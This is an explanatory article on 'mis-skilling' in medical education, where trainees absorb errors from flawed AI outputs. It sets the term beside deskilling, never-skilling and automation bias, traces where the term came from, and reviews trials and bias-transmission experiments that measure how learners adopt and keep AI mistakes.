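# Mis-skilling: how learners absorb errors from flawed AI outputs

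## What mis-skilling means and where the term comes from

Mis-skilling is a term from medical education. A trainee is mis-skilled when they take an artificial intelligence (AI) system's error as correct and absorb it into their own knowledge or habits, so that they keep making the error without the system. Medical educators usually mention mis-skilling together with deskilling, which is losing a skill by relying on AI to do the task, and never-skilling, which is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Much of the current worry is about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which can give wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

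Suppose a student revising anaemia asks a chatbot how to read a ferritin result. Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and a low level in the blood is good evidence of iron deficiency. The chatbot tells the student that a normal level rules out iron deficiency. That is false as a general rule because inflammation raises ferritin, so a patient with rheumatoid arthritis can have a normal result and still lack iron. The student writes the rule down. Eight months later, on a ward and with no chatbot open, the student sees an anaemic patient with rheumatoid arthritis and a normal ferritin, rules out iron deficiency and orders no further iron tests.

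### What mis-skilling is not

The chatbot's sentence about ferritin is a hallucination, the usual name for false content that a language model generates in a confident tone. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, calls hallucination "a property of the output". It exists whether or not anyone believes it, and a student who checks it against a textbook comes to no harm. Mis-skilling happens to the learner, and it can start without a hallucination. A program that marks fractures on X-rays writes no prose, yet a trainee who works beside it for a year could learn to overlook the fractures it misses.

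If the student had followed the chatbot's rule while it was still on the screen, the fault would have been automation bias. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes this as a tendency to accept automated recommendations without enough checking, or to neglect evidence against them. It can take the form of commission, where wrong advice replaces a correct judgement, or of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. Neither form necessarily has a lasting effect, since someone who follows bad advice may reason well later without the program. Psychologists have begun to test whether people keep making the error after they stop using the AI, which they call bias transmission.

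Deskilling and never-skilling both leave people lacking a skill they should have. A haematologist who has let software interpret iron studies for ten years, and now hesitates over results they once read at a glance, has deskilled. The standard example of evidence for deskilling is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Communications of the ACM reports that when endoscopists in the study who routinely used AI during colonoscopies had to work without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A student who pastes every set of iron results into a chatbot and never works one through has no such skill to lose, and is never-skilled. The student with the ferritin rule, by contrast, has a method that comes readily to mind but gives the wrong answer.

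In *AI as Teammate*, a theoretical paper on dividing clinical tasks between trainees, teachers and AI, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call mis-skilling a "constructive" harm because it builds a wrong understanding. They think this also makes it harder to notice than deskilling, which shows up as a decline if someone kept the earlier results, whereas mis-skilling "presents itself as learning". They acknowledge that this is conjecture, but it's easy to imagine in the ferritin case, where the student would count that evening's revision as a success. They add that learners may have to unlearn the wrong understanding before they can acquire the right one, and that unlearning is harder than learning from scratch.

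### Where the word came from

Related words are older than medical AI. According to World Wide Words' *Upskilling*, the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first citation for "upskilling", meaning raising workers' skills through training, dates from 1983. The medical literature contains conflicting accounts of who first used "mis-skilling" for errors learned from AI.

An early and influential definition of mis-skilling comes from Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, whose review article *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2025. They define it as "reinforcement of incorrect behavior due to AI errors or bias". The definition appears in a passage on cognitive off-loading, which means handing mental work to a tool to free working memory. They argue that off-loading rote tasks can help a learner, but that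 off-loading clinical reasoning "can potentially lead to" automation bias, deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. They present mis-skilling as a risk, with no finding yet to support it. They also attach a citation to their list of definitions, which suggests that they took the terms from elsewhere.

Abdulnour had co-written a two-page piece with Bowen in the same journal a few issues earlier. Tsim and colleagues credit that piece, together with a 2026 article by Keren, Desai and West in *JAMA*, with introducing the three concepts into medical education. Greengrass instead credits Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, with introducing the terms as a set. That attribution can't be right, because their short article appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2025, two months after the review. Probably the three words were in use together by the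 middle of 2025 and no one has a secure claim to having coined the last of them.

Berzin and Topol describe mis-skilling as "adopting errors or bias from AI". They mostly discuss other topics, citing automated reading of electrocardiograms and radiological images as evidence of skill attrition, which is closer to deskilling.

Ke and colleagues (2026) gave the term its most detailed treatment so far in a Perspective article in *Nature Medicine*, though it is secondary there too, because the article is mainly about never-skilling. In Quinn's account of their scheme, mis-skilling is the acquisition of flawed reasoning patterns through uncritical acceptance of incorrect or biased AI output. Ke and colleagues also note that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and in their view don't need to. Never-skilling may therefore involve a skill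 that medicine can do without. It is hard to think of a similarly harmless case of mis-skilling, because believing a false rule, such as the ferritin rule, benefits no one.

Medical educators quickly adopted the terms. In slides for the Association of American Medical Colleges, Ledford, McFarlane and colleagues included all three in their first learning objective. *Questions on AI in education* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, explains mis-skilling for general readers as "learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools", and reports that the Association has made these risks a central part of its national training for medical teachers. Research has progressed more slowly. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) found several papers warning of the three risks, but little data, and reports that often seem to contradict each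 other.

### Where the definitions differ

These similar-sounding definitions differ on what the harm is. For Abdulnour and colleagues it is in behaviour, which in the ferritin case means the student's failure to order iron tests. Their word "reinforcement" also covers errors the learner already held, so their definition includes a student who half believed the ferritin rule before the chatbot encouraged the belief. Ke and colleagues speak of acquiring the flawed pattern, which fits that student less well.

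Berzin and Topol's "adopting errors", like Wisconsin's "wrong lessons", reads most naturally as a claim about belief: the student thinks the rule is true and would write it in an exam. Ke and colleagues locate the error deeper, in the schema, the organised knowledge a clinician uses to recognise a type of case and judge what fits it. In Quinn's account of their view, AI errors contaminate the schema and so distort diagnosis or treatment systematically. Greengrass makes a similar argument about illness scripts, a clinician's stored pictures of how diseases typically present. In never-skilling the script never forms, in deskilling it forms and then decays, and in mis-skilling it forms inaccurately or becomes inaccurate. On this account, the ferritin student pictures iron deficiency as always involving low ferritin, so an iron-deficient patient whose inflammation has raised the ferritin into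 the normal range does not fit that picture.

An examiner would have to look for different things under each definition. Wrong behaviour shows in test orders and prescriptions, and a wrong belief shows in the answer to a direct question. A distorted schema may show only across several cases, including some the learner has never seen.

Bias is the best reason to consider a learner's schema as well as their stated beliefs. Quinn, following Ke and colleagues, lists internalising biased diagnostic associations, for example by race or gender, as a form of mis-skilling. A trainee who spends months with a tool that ranks heart disease too low in women may come to suspect heart disease less often in women. That trainee could sincerely deny holding any such rule, so asking about their beliefs would not reveal the bias.

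Tsim and colleagues extend the term further, to include "contextually inappropriate" schemas. This would cover advice that is sound only in some settings, such as an antibiotic recommendation that suits the bacteria in one hospital but not in another. The extension is sensible, but it makes errors harder to identify because someone has to decide what the right answer was in that setting.

Sources also disagree about who is at risk. The *npj Digital Medicine* editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) associates deskilling with experienced clinicians and "misskilling" with the next generation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* likewise treats never-skilling and mis-skilling as the more fundamental concern for younger clinicians. According to Quinn, Ke and colleagues hold that mis-skilling can occur at any stage of training when people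 accept AI output without verifying it. Greengrass extends it to any stage of a career, and *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* applies the term to physicians in general.

The broader view is more convincing. Mis-skilling can affect anyone who can't tell that an answer is wrong, whereas never-skilling is almost by definition limited to the young, because it happens before a skill has formed. Tsim and colleagues see the danger in learners who know something about a task but too little to verify the AI's output, and a consultant facing a new drug or an unfamiliar test is in that position. Students are in it more often, which is a good reason to study them first.

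### The unaided test

Under any of these definitions, one can test for mis-skilling by giving the learner a case of the kind the AI got wrong, without the AI's help. The error counts as mis-skilling only if the learner repeats it. Quinn's list, which follows Ke and colleagues, includes nearly the same condition, "repeated reproduction of AI-generated errors in independent reasoning", and Greengrass argues that evaluations of clinical AI should measure how clinicians later perform without it.

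To show mis-skilling, a study must find that learners make the same error as the AI when they work without it. An unaided wrong answer could also come from ignorance, tiredness or a bad lecture, and people misread ferritin long before chatbots existed. If students who never saw the chatbot make the same mistake just as often, the mistake can't be attributed to the chatbot. A study therefore needs to compare learners either with themselves before they used the AI or with similar learners who had no AI or had correct advice. Mis-skilling is also easier to detect if the AI repeats its error on the same type of case, because investigators then know where to look.

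| | What the person could do before using AI | What an unaided test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Anything from nothing to expert work | Possibly no fault at all |
| Deskilling | Read iron results well | Slower or less accurate reading than before |
| Never-skilling | Not yet read them | No reliable method, and mistakes of many kinds |
| Mis-skilling | Read them well, badly or not at all | The AI's own mistake, on the cases where the AI made it |

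The criterion is strict and excludes much that people rightly worry about. A doctor who follows wrong advice on the screen can badly injure a patient without being mis-skilled. Tsim and colleagues count a randomised trial of misleading AI explanations as direct evidence of mis-skilling, but under this criterion it qualifies only to the extent that the students repeated the errors after the explanations were gone. The criterion doesn't specify how much later an error must recur, but a mistake repeated after eight months on a ward is much stronger evidence that the learner has absorbed it than one repeated after ten minutes, which might be little more than a fresh memory.

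### How exposed trainees are

Benton and colleagues (2026) surveyed graduate medical trainees, who are doctors training in a specialty after medical school, and published the results in *Surgery*. According to Tsim and colleagues' account of the survey, 85.5% of the trainees said they already used AI tools, and 97.1% said they had received no formal instruction in AI. More than a third of the trainees who were highly familiar with AI still reported low confidence in using it.

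The 85.5% figure covers clinical decision support, academic writing and research together, and a trainee who uses a chatbot to tidy the English of a manuscript is unlikely to learn a false rule about ferritin. The figure for missing instruction is in some ways more informative, since it suggests that hardly any of these doctors had been formally taught when to doubt an AI system's answer. Neither figure measures how often the tools were wrong or how often trainees believed the wrong answers. On the second point, Abdulnour and colleagues cite one study in which over a third of advanced medical students failed to notice when an LLM answered questions about clinical cases wrongly.

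## How learners come to accept a wrong AI answer

Learners need some knowledge of a topic to check a chatbot's answer about it. The chatbot's false rule about ferritin was consistent with everything the student revising anaemia already knew. A student who understood how inflammation affects ferritin would have spotted the error, but would have had little need to ask the question.

People who don't know enough to judge an answer often judge the speaker instead. A junior doctor who is unsure about ferritin hesitates or tells the student to look it up. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, argue that language models remove this clue because they write explanations to fit whatever conclusion they have reached. A wrong diagnosis therefore comes with an explanation as fluent as one for a right diagnosis. In the paper's example, a sentence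 attributing a raised ST segment on a heart tracing to a heart attack sounds just as authoritative when the patient has pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can produce a similar tracing.

An explanation can make a wrong answer convincing without containing an invented fact. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had an LLM explain another AI system's verdicts on photographs of skin. In one case, the system had mistaken an atypical but benign mole for melanoma, and the LLM's explanation included the fact that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Such asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but atypical moles can show it too, and a layperson would have no way of knowing how much weight to give it. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that laypeople in the study found explanations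 more convincing when they were vague or generic.

Khanna and colleagues put the effect of a fluent explanation into a formula. Suppose a student choosing among five drugs gives drug B a 30% chance of being right, and an AI system that is right 73% of the time recommends B. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief on new evidence, gives the student's new belief in B when *w* is 1:

(0.30 × 0.73 × *w*) ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 × *w* + 0.70 × 0.0675)

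The 0.0675 is the AI's 27% error rate divided among the four other drugs. With *w* at 1, the student's belief in B comes to 82%, which is how far the recommendation alone should move it. In the model, an explanation raises *w* according to how convincing it sounds and how susceptible the student is. If it doubles *w*, the student's belief in B rises to 90%. Since *w* doesn't depend on whether B is right, a wrong recommendation gets the same boost as a right one. The model assumes that explanations for wrong and right answers are equally fluent, which is reasonable for current LLMs.

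### Passive reading and overestimated knowledge

Tsim and colleagues propose two routes from a plausible error to mis-skilling. In the first, the learner rightly treats the AI as an aid to their own reasoning but reads its output passively, without comparing it with what they would have thought. The ferritin student who copies the rule into their notes is an example. A supervisor would struggle to spot this because passive reading looks much like careful reading.

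On the second route, the learner overestimates their own knowledge and reviews the AI's work as a senior doctor might, but knows too little for the check to work. Suppose the student tests the ferritin rule against two patients they remember, neither of whom had inflammation. The rule fits both, so the student trusts it more than if they had never checked.

Both routes are conjectures. Tsim and colleagues call their claims "theoretically grounded hypotheses rather than established findings" and propose studies to test them. The evidence that medical students overrate themselves is stronger. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year students working with virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had taken a history and carried out an examination. The study did not test whether these students would also overestimate their ability to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

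### Following a plausible error

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that novices follow plausible errors. The randomised trial enrolled 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main clinical rotations. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 saw no explanation, another saw correct AI-generated explanations, and the third saw misleading ones, which often started from accurate premises and reached a false conclusion.

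In *Study*, a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) writes that students without explanations got 21% of the questions right, compared with 23% for those given correct explanations and 9% for those given misleading ones. The misleading explanations cut the odds of a correct answer to about 0.36 times the odds without an explanation. They also steered students towards the wrong option they promoted, which made up 70% of the wrong answers in the misled group and 25% in the group without explanations. Multiplying these shares by the error rates suggests that students chose the promoted option about 64% of the time with a misleading explanation and about 20% of the time without one. On the most persuasive questions, the figure reached 82%.

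The students without explanations were probably close to guessing. If each question had five options, as licensing questions commonly do, blind guessing would score 20%, and a quarter of the wrong guesses would fall on any given wrong option. Their results were 21% and 25%, respectively. The trial therefore shows how learners with almost no relevant knowledge respond to a persuasive error. It is weaker evidence about half-informed learners, the group Tsim and colleagues worry about most.

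Correct explanations barely helped, which is also odd. If a fluent explanation can draw students to a wrong option, a correct one should draw them to the right option. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* relates the result to evidence that people learn less deeply from ready-made answers. That could explain a poor score a week later, but not a failure to pick the right option while reading an explanation of it. Perhaps the correct explanations indicated the answer less clearly than the misleading ones did. The claim that AI errors do more harm than correct AI guidance does good rests on this unexplained result, and other experiments have found substantial benefits from correct advice.

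### How scores can rise while learners take on errors

In the misleading arm of Teng and colleagues' study, every explanation was wrong. Working AI systems usually give some correct explanations, so a learner can adopt errors from them while the learner's overall score improves.

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 students in the fourth to sixth years of medical school in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 cases, for 3,855 decisions in all. In each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and divided the points again. Half the students saw only the recommendation, while the other half also saw an explanation. Accuracy here means the average share of points that students gave the right drug after seeing the advice.

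| | AI right (73% of cases) | AI wrong (27% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87.4% | 14.3% | 67.7% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% | 70.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | +6.3 | −4.9 | +3.3 |

The last column weights the other two by how often the AI was right. Explanations added 6.3 points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, which is worth 4.6 points overall, and subtracted 4.9 points in the 27% where it was wrong, which reduces the total by 1.3. The net gain is about 3.3 points. A course director who looked only at this average would correctly conclude that explanations had improved the students' decisions, but would not see that students had also moved further towards the AI's mistakes.

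The experiment had no group that decided without AI, so the 4.9 points measure only the harm the explanation added. The recommendation alone was probably harmful too. When students initially favoured the right drug and the AI then recommended a wrong one, they ended up giving the right drug only 35.7% of their points without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* found a similar pattern when inexperienced residents read children's X-rays. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, for a net gain of 2.6 percentage points.

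The most encouraging trial for students has the same problem. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) randomised 68 students in Marburg to diagnose three written cases with or without ChatGPT. Both groups could use books and websites. Students with ChatGPT named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with ChatGPT got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

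Several things could explain why these students gained so much when Teng and colleagues' students did not. The chatbot's first suggestion was right 71.6% of the time, and the students wrote down their own diagnosis before consulting it. They could also question its answer or look things up elsewhere. But on the one case where the chatbot was usually wrong, it made their diagnoses worse.

The case described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who had had symptoms for four months. Before opening ChatGPT, 73.5% of the 34 students in the chatbot group diagnosed her correctly. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition starts before the age of 16. Afterwards, only 52.9% of the students were right, and the number choosing juvenile idiopathic arthritis had risen from one to 13. Two students asked the chatbot about the age limit and kept their correct answer.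 That one fact was enough for them to reject the suggestion, but they had to suspect that age mattered before they could ask about it.

Roemer and colleagues report that students over-relied on wrong advice in 8 of 29 instances. They seem to define over-reliance narrowly, since 13 students settled on the juvenile disease in this case alone.

### Confidence rises either way

A learner who has accepted a wrong answer could still catch the error if doubt prompts them to look it up or ask someone. This only helps if they doubt the answers that are actually wrong, which depends on confidence calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right.

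In Teng and colleagues' trial, explanations raised confidence by almost the same amount whether they were correct or misleading. Solan gives average ratings, on a three-point scale, of 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident either way. But the misled group gave only about 80 correct answers in total, so the trial had limited power to detect a difference in that group.

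Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by how heavily students concentrated their points on one drug, from 0.2 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised average confidence from 0.840 to 0.886. Students who read a wrong recommendation with an explanation were about as confident as students who read a right one without an explanation (0.890).

Some of the students saw the AI's uncertainty, in the form "70% drug B, 30% drug A", instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 3.1 points for students who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the percentages made the harm worse. But even with an explanation, students who saw percentages gave the right drug 11.6% of their points, compared with 7.3% for those who saw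 a single drug. The percentages therefore seem to have offered some protection, much of which the explanation removed.

Learners' average confidence can roughly match their accuracy even when their confidence in each answer doesn't indicate whether it is right. After using ChatGPT, the students in the rheumatology trial were slightly less confident, on average, than their accuracy warranted. Roemer and colleagues call this shift towards underconfidence "mis-skilling", which stretches the term, since the students had not learned an error from the chatbot. More worryingly, Roemer and colleagues found no link between confidence and accuracy on individual answers after the students used the chatbot, whereas higher confidence had previously gone with a greater chance of being right. The students could therefore no longer rely on how sure they felt to decide which diagnoses to double-check.

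In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reading mammograms changed their classification in 9.7% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so a second look alone might have raised their confidence.

### Whether expertise protects

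If learners accept errors because they lack the knowledge to check them, experts should be harder to mislead. The best-known evidence that they are is Xu and colleagues' skin study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In its first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, of which the AI classified ten correctly and two wrongly. With LLM explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With only the AI's verdict and confidence level, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Because the AI was usually right, accuracy with LLM explanations still rose by 7.7 points overall.

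In the second part, wrong advice hardly affected the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, attributes this to an expert's ability to test an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Xu's account fits the idea of a missing schema well.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the physicians had a different and much harder task. They had to name the skin disease in a photograph, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points.

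Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians and found more "deferential" participants among the students, meaning people who answered correctly only when the AI did. But each participant saw just two or three images that the AI got wrong, and the task was so hard that many could have been labeled deferential simply because they didn't know the answers. The gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect dermatology knowledge as well as trust in the AI.

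Other results suggest that expertise protects only partially. When the physicians in the skin study saw the AI's suggestion and an LLM explanation before forming their own view, the share who counted as deferential rose by 19 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training on AI, reasoned less well when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. In the study that Abdulnour and colleagues cite, the students who missed an LLM's wrong answers were advanced students.

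Khanna and colleagues' data suggest that knowledge protects people better when they are sure of it. Among the more able students, explanations of wrong advice reduced the points given to the right drug by 12.4 for those who were unsure and 5.9 for those who were confident. The drop was only 3.7 among less able but confident students, the group that Tsim and colleagues' second route would suggest is most at risk. This doesn't refute the second route, because those students gave the right drug just 8.6% of their points even without an explanation, so that figure could not fall much further. Confidence about a drug is also different from confidence in one's ability to check a chatbot. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a learner can know the right answer and still give it up.

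### Acceptance is not yet mis-skilling

Tsim and colleagues count one trial, by Teng and colleagues, as direct evidence of mis-skilling. The trial's published abstract, Solan's report and the *npj Digital Medicine* editorial all describe how students answered while they could see the explanations, and none mentions a later test without AI. On that evidence, the trial shows only automation bias. Automation bias is a precondition of mis-skilling because a student who rejects a wrong answer is unlikely to learn it.

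The other experiments have the same limit. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study gave their final answers straight after reading the advice. Some participants in the skin study reconsidered their decisions with the AI's output hidden, but they were looking at the same photograph they had just judged with the AI's help. In the Marburg trial, 13 students finished the second case believing that a 20-year-old with four months of symptoms had juvenile idiopathic arthritis. The third case was about lupus, so the trial could not show whether they would repeat the mistake with a similar patient.

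## Whether the error remains when the AI is gone

Psychologists have tested whether the error remains when the AI is gone, which the medical trials did not, but on a much simpler task. Participants work with an AI that keeps making the same error, then work without it while the researchers count how often they make that error. Most of the evidence for bias transmission comes from these experiments.

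### The first experiments

The method comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants sorted pictures of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each picture was a grid of dark pink and light yellow cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. For half the participants a dark majority meant disease, and for the other half a light majority did. This difference didn't affect the results. In the AI group, a label above each picture read "positive" or "negative", and it was right for every mix of colours except one. In the version where a dark majority meant disease, samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells were negative, but the AI always labelled them positive.

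The first of the three experiments had no unaided phase, so it could show only automation bias. People with the AI misclassified 2.2 of the ten samples it got wrong, against 0.7 for people working alone. The second experiment added an unaided phase, in which the AI group sorted 25 more samples without help after the first 60. Their error rate on the 40%-dark samples was 35% with the AI and 18% without it, while a control group that never had the AI stayed at 5% or 6%. In the third experiment, the AI group's error rate hardly fell, from 37% to 33%.

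In the third experiment, half the participants worked alone before using the AI instead of after, to test whether practising first would protect them. It did not, as their error rate rose from 7% alone to 37% with the AI. Suspicion didn't offer much protection either, since about four-fifths of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors that remained. People who have been reading labels may need time to start looking at the tissue properly again, without having learned anything false, or they may have picked up a new rule. Two results favour a learned rule. Slow readjustment should wear off over the unaided samples, but in the third experiment the errors showed no significant decline. It should also cause mistakes on the mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to an even split,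 but former AI users got only 1% or 2% of those wrong.

### Medical students and an invented disease

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 86 first- and third-year medical students. The students practised on 12 samples, and then half of them sorted 60 samples with the AI and half without. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells. None of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so that students would not distrust the AI from the start. Everyone then sorted 25 new samples unaided, including five ambiguous ones with equal numbers of dark and light cells. After the practice round, the students got no feedback on their answers.

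On the type the AI got wrong, the AI group's error rate was 35% with the AI present and 26% after its removal. The control group's was 1% both times. The AI therefore added 34 percentage points of error while it was present, and 25 of those points, about three quarters, remained after it was removed.

The ambiguous samples had no right answer because they were split evenly between light and dark cells. In 76% of cases, students who had used the AI gave these samples the label that it had wrongly given the 40%-dark samples, compared with 39% for the controls. The error had spread to a kind of sample the AI had never labelled. Its effect was also larger there than on the 40%-dark samples, probably because students could still see that most cells in the 40%-dark samples were light, whereas the ambiguous samples had no majority to help them correct the error.

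Good habits seem to have carried over too. On all the other unaided samples, the AI group made almost no errors, while the control group had a 2% error rate. This benefit is less certain than the harm because the significance test appears to treat every decision as independent, even though each student made many, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

Of the 20 unaided samples that had a right answer, five were of the type the AI had got wrong. The AI group averaged 5 × 0.26 = 1.3 errors on those five and almost none on the other 15. The controls averaged 5 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.35 errors across all 20, so students did better without the AI on this mix. On these rounded figures, if that type made up less than about 7% of cases, the students who had used the AI would make fewer errors overall, and an examiner looking only at total scores would see an improvement.

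The share of the error that remains varies considerably between experiments. The table includes the unwarned participants from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which used the same task. Figures in brackets are for people working without AI.

| Experiment | Errors with AI on | Errors after removal | Share of excess that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adults, 2023, second experiment | 35% (6%) | 18% (5%) | 45% |
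| Online adults, 2023, third experiment | 37% (7%) | 33% (7%) | 87% |
| Medical students, 2025 | 35% (1%) | 26% (1%) | 74% |
| Online adults, 2026, no warning | 35% (4%) | 24% (6%) | 58% |

In the third experiment of 2023, the comparison group had the AI by the second phase, so the table uses that group's earlier unaided rate twice. It's not clear why the share varies so much. Longer exposure doesn't explain it, because the highest share followed the shortest exposure, 40 samples instead of 60.

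### How a label becomes a rule

Vicente and colleagues suggest that students learned the error simply by repeatedly seeing the same kind of sample paired with the same label. People are good at spotting patterns, and they readily copy a source they consider competent. The AI seemed competent because it was right about everything else.

A small change of rule would explain the whole pattern. The students began with the rule that a sample is positive if more than half its cells are dark. The AI's labels fit a threshold of about a third instead. A student who switched to that threshold would misclassify the 40%-dark samples, call the evenly split ones positive, and get everything else right, which is close to what happened on average.

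However, the averages probably combine people who repeated the error on most samples with people who repeated it on hardly any. In the third experiment of 2023, the unaided error rate averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across participants. If everyone had been equally likely to err, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 15 points.

The medical students who made more of the AI's errors also rated it more helpful. The correlation was 0.74 for errors made with the AI and 0.63 for errors made afterwards, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Vicente and colleagues read this as a sign that a favourable attitude to AI encourages over-reliance, but the errors could also have caused the high ratings. Students rated the AI at the end, without having learned their scores, and someone who has adopted the AI's rule will think it was nearly always right.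 The correlation was also absent from the third experiment of 2023, so helpfulness ratings don't reliably identify who is at risk.

### How far the result reaches

These are the clearest demonstrations that people repeat an AI's error when they no longer have the AI, and they meet most of the conditions for showing mis-skilling. However, they differ greatly from the case of the student with the ferritin rule.

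The most serious limit is that the unaided samples came straight after the aided ones. In the 2026 version, participants finished the whole task in about 13 minutes. The experiments therefore can't show whether a student would still use the rule next term or forget it by the evening. Vicente and colleagues call for a test after a gap.

The task was also artificial. The students had learned the correct rule minutes earlier, and had no patients to worry about and no other knowledge to check the labels against. That could exaggerate the effect, since a rule learned from 12 practice samples is presumably easier to dislodge than knowledge from years of studying physiology. Vicente and colleagues argue instead that an AI that can mislead people on a task this easy could mislead them more when the evidence is hard to read. Both arguments are reasonable, and the experiment can't show which is right.

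The lack of feedback is more realistic than it seems. On a ward, a blood test or a supervisor will expose some mistakes, but the student who orders no further iron tests will not see the result that would have shown the error. Feedback would probably weaken bias transmission most where learners quickly find out the correct answer.

Finally, the AI gave labels without explanations. These experiments show that people can learn from an AI without access to its reasoning, contrary to what some researchers had thought. They don't show whether an LLM's explanation would make an error more likely to persist. It might, because the student would learn a reason as well as an answer, but it might also give an alert student something to check.

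### Evidence from a clinic and from other tasks

Kwong and colleagues (2024) present a case study from clinical practice at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, where nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard worked with an AI model that used kidney ultrasounds to predict which children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine, had a serious obstruction. The model was in a silent trial, so it ran on current patients but its predictions were not used in their care. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Rickard found she could anticipate the model's predictions, and over three years the share of children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%.

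The clinician made these decisions unaided, about real patients and over years, which no laboratory study can offer. But the study followed one person and had no comparison group, and a clinician who sees up to 100 such children a month might well order fewer scans after three years anyway. The hospital also regards the change as an improvement. If the model did cause it, the case shows that exposure to a model can alter a clinician's judgement even when it gives no advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the same process could make judgement worse.

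Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found similar drift in non-medical tasks. In one, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered first, then saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards "sad". Before seeing any of the AI's answers, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last block of trials with the AI, 61.4% of their first answers were "sad". People who saw other humans' answers showed no such drift, though those answers were also less biased than the AI's.

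Those first answers were unaided only in the sense that participants had not yet seen the AI's response to that set of faces. They can't have been copying it, but the AI was still part of the task, and they had seen its response to the previous set moments before.

Only one of the main experiments tested people after the exposure had ended. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards they chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. The question has no correct answer, so the change is a shifted association rather than an ordinary error. It is similar to a trainee coming to suspect heart disease less often in women, and brief glimpses of pictures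 were enough to cause it. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long such effects last.

### Why random errors may teach less

In all the tissue studies, sometimes called the Lindsay syndrome experiments after their invented disease, the AI's errors were systematic. Random errors can mislead someone at the time, but they don't add up to a false pattern. If the AI's ten mistakes had been spread evenly across the six types of sample, each type would still have carried the right label about eight times in ten, and a student who learned the usual label for each type would have learned the correct rule.

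Glickman and Sharot tested this directly. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right, and worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one was wrong by random amounts in both directions. The random algorithm's errors were as large on average as the biased one's. After 30 trials with the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates had risen by about 2 percentage points. The random one produced no significant change.

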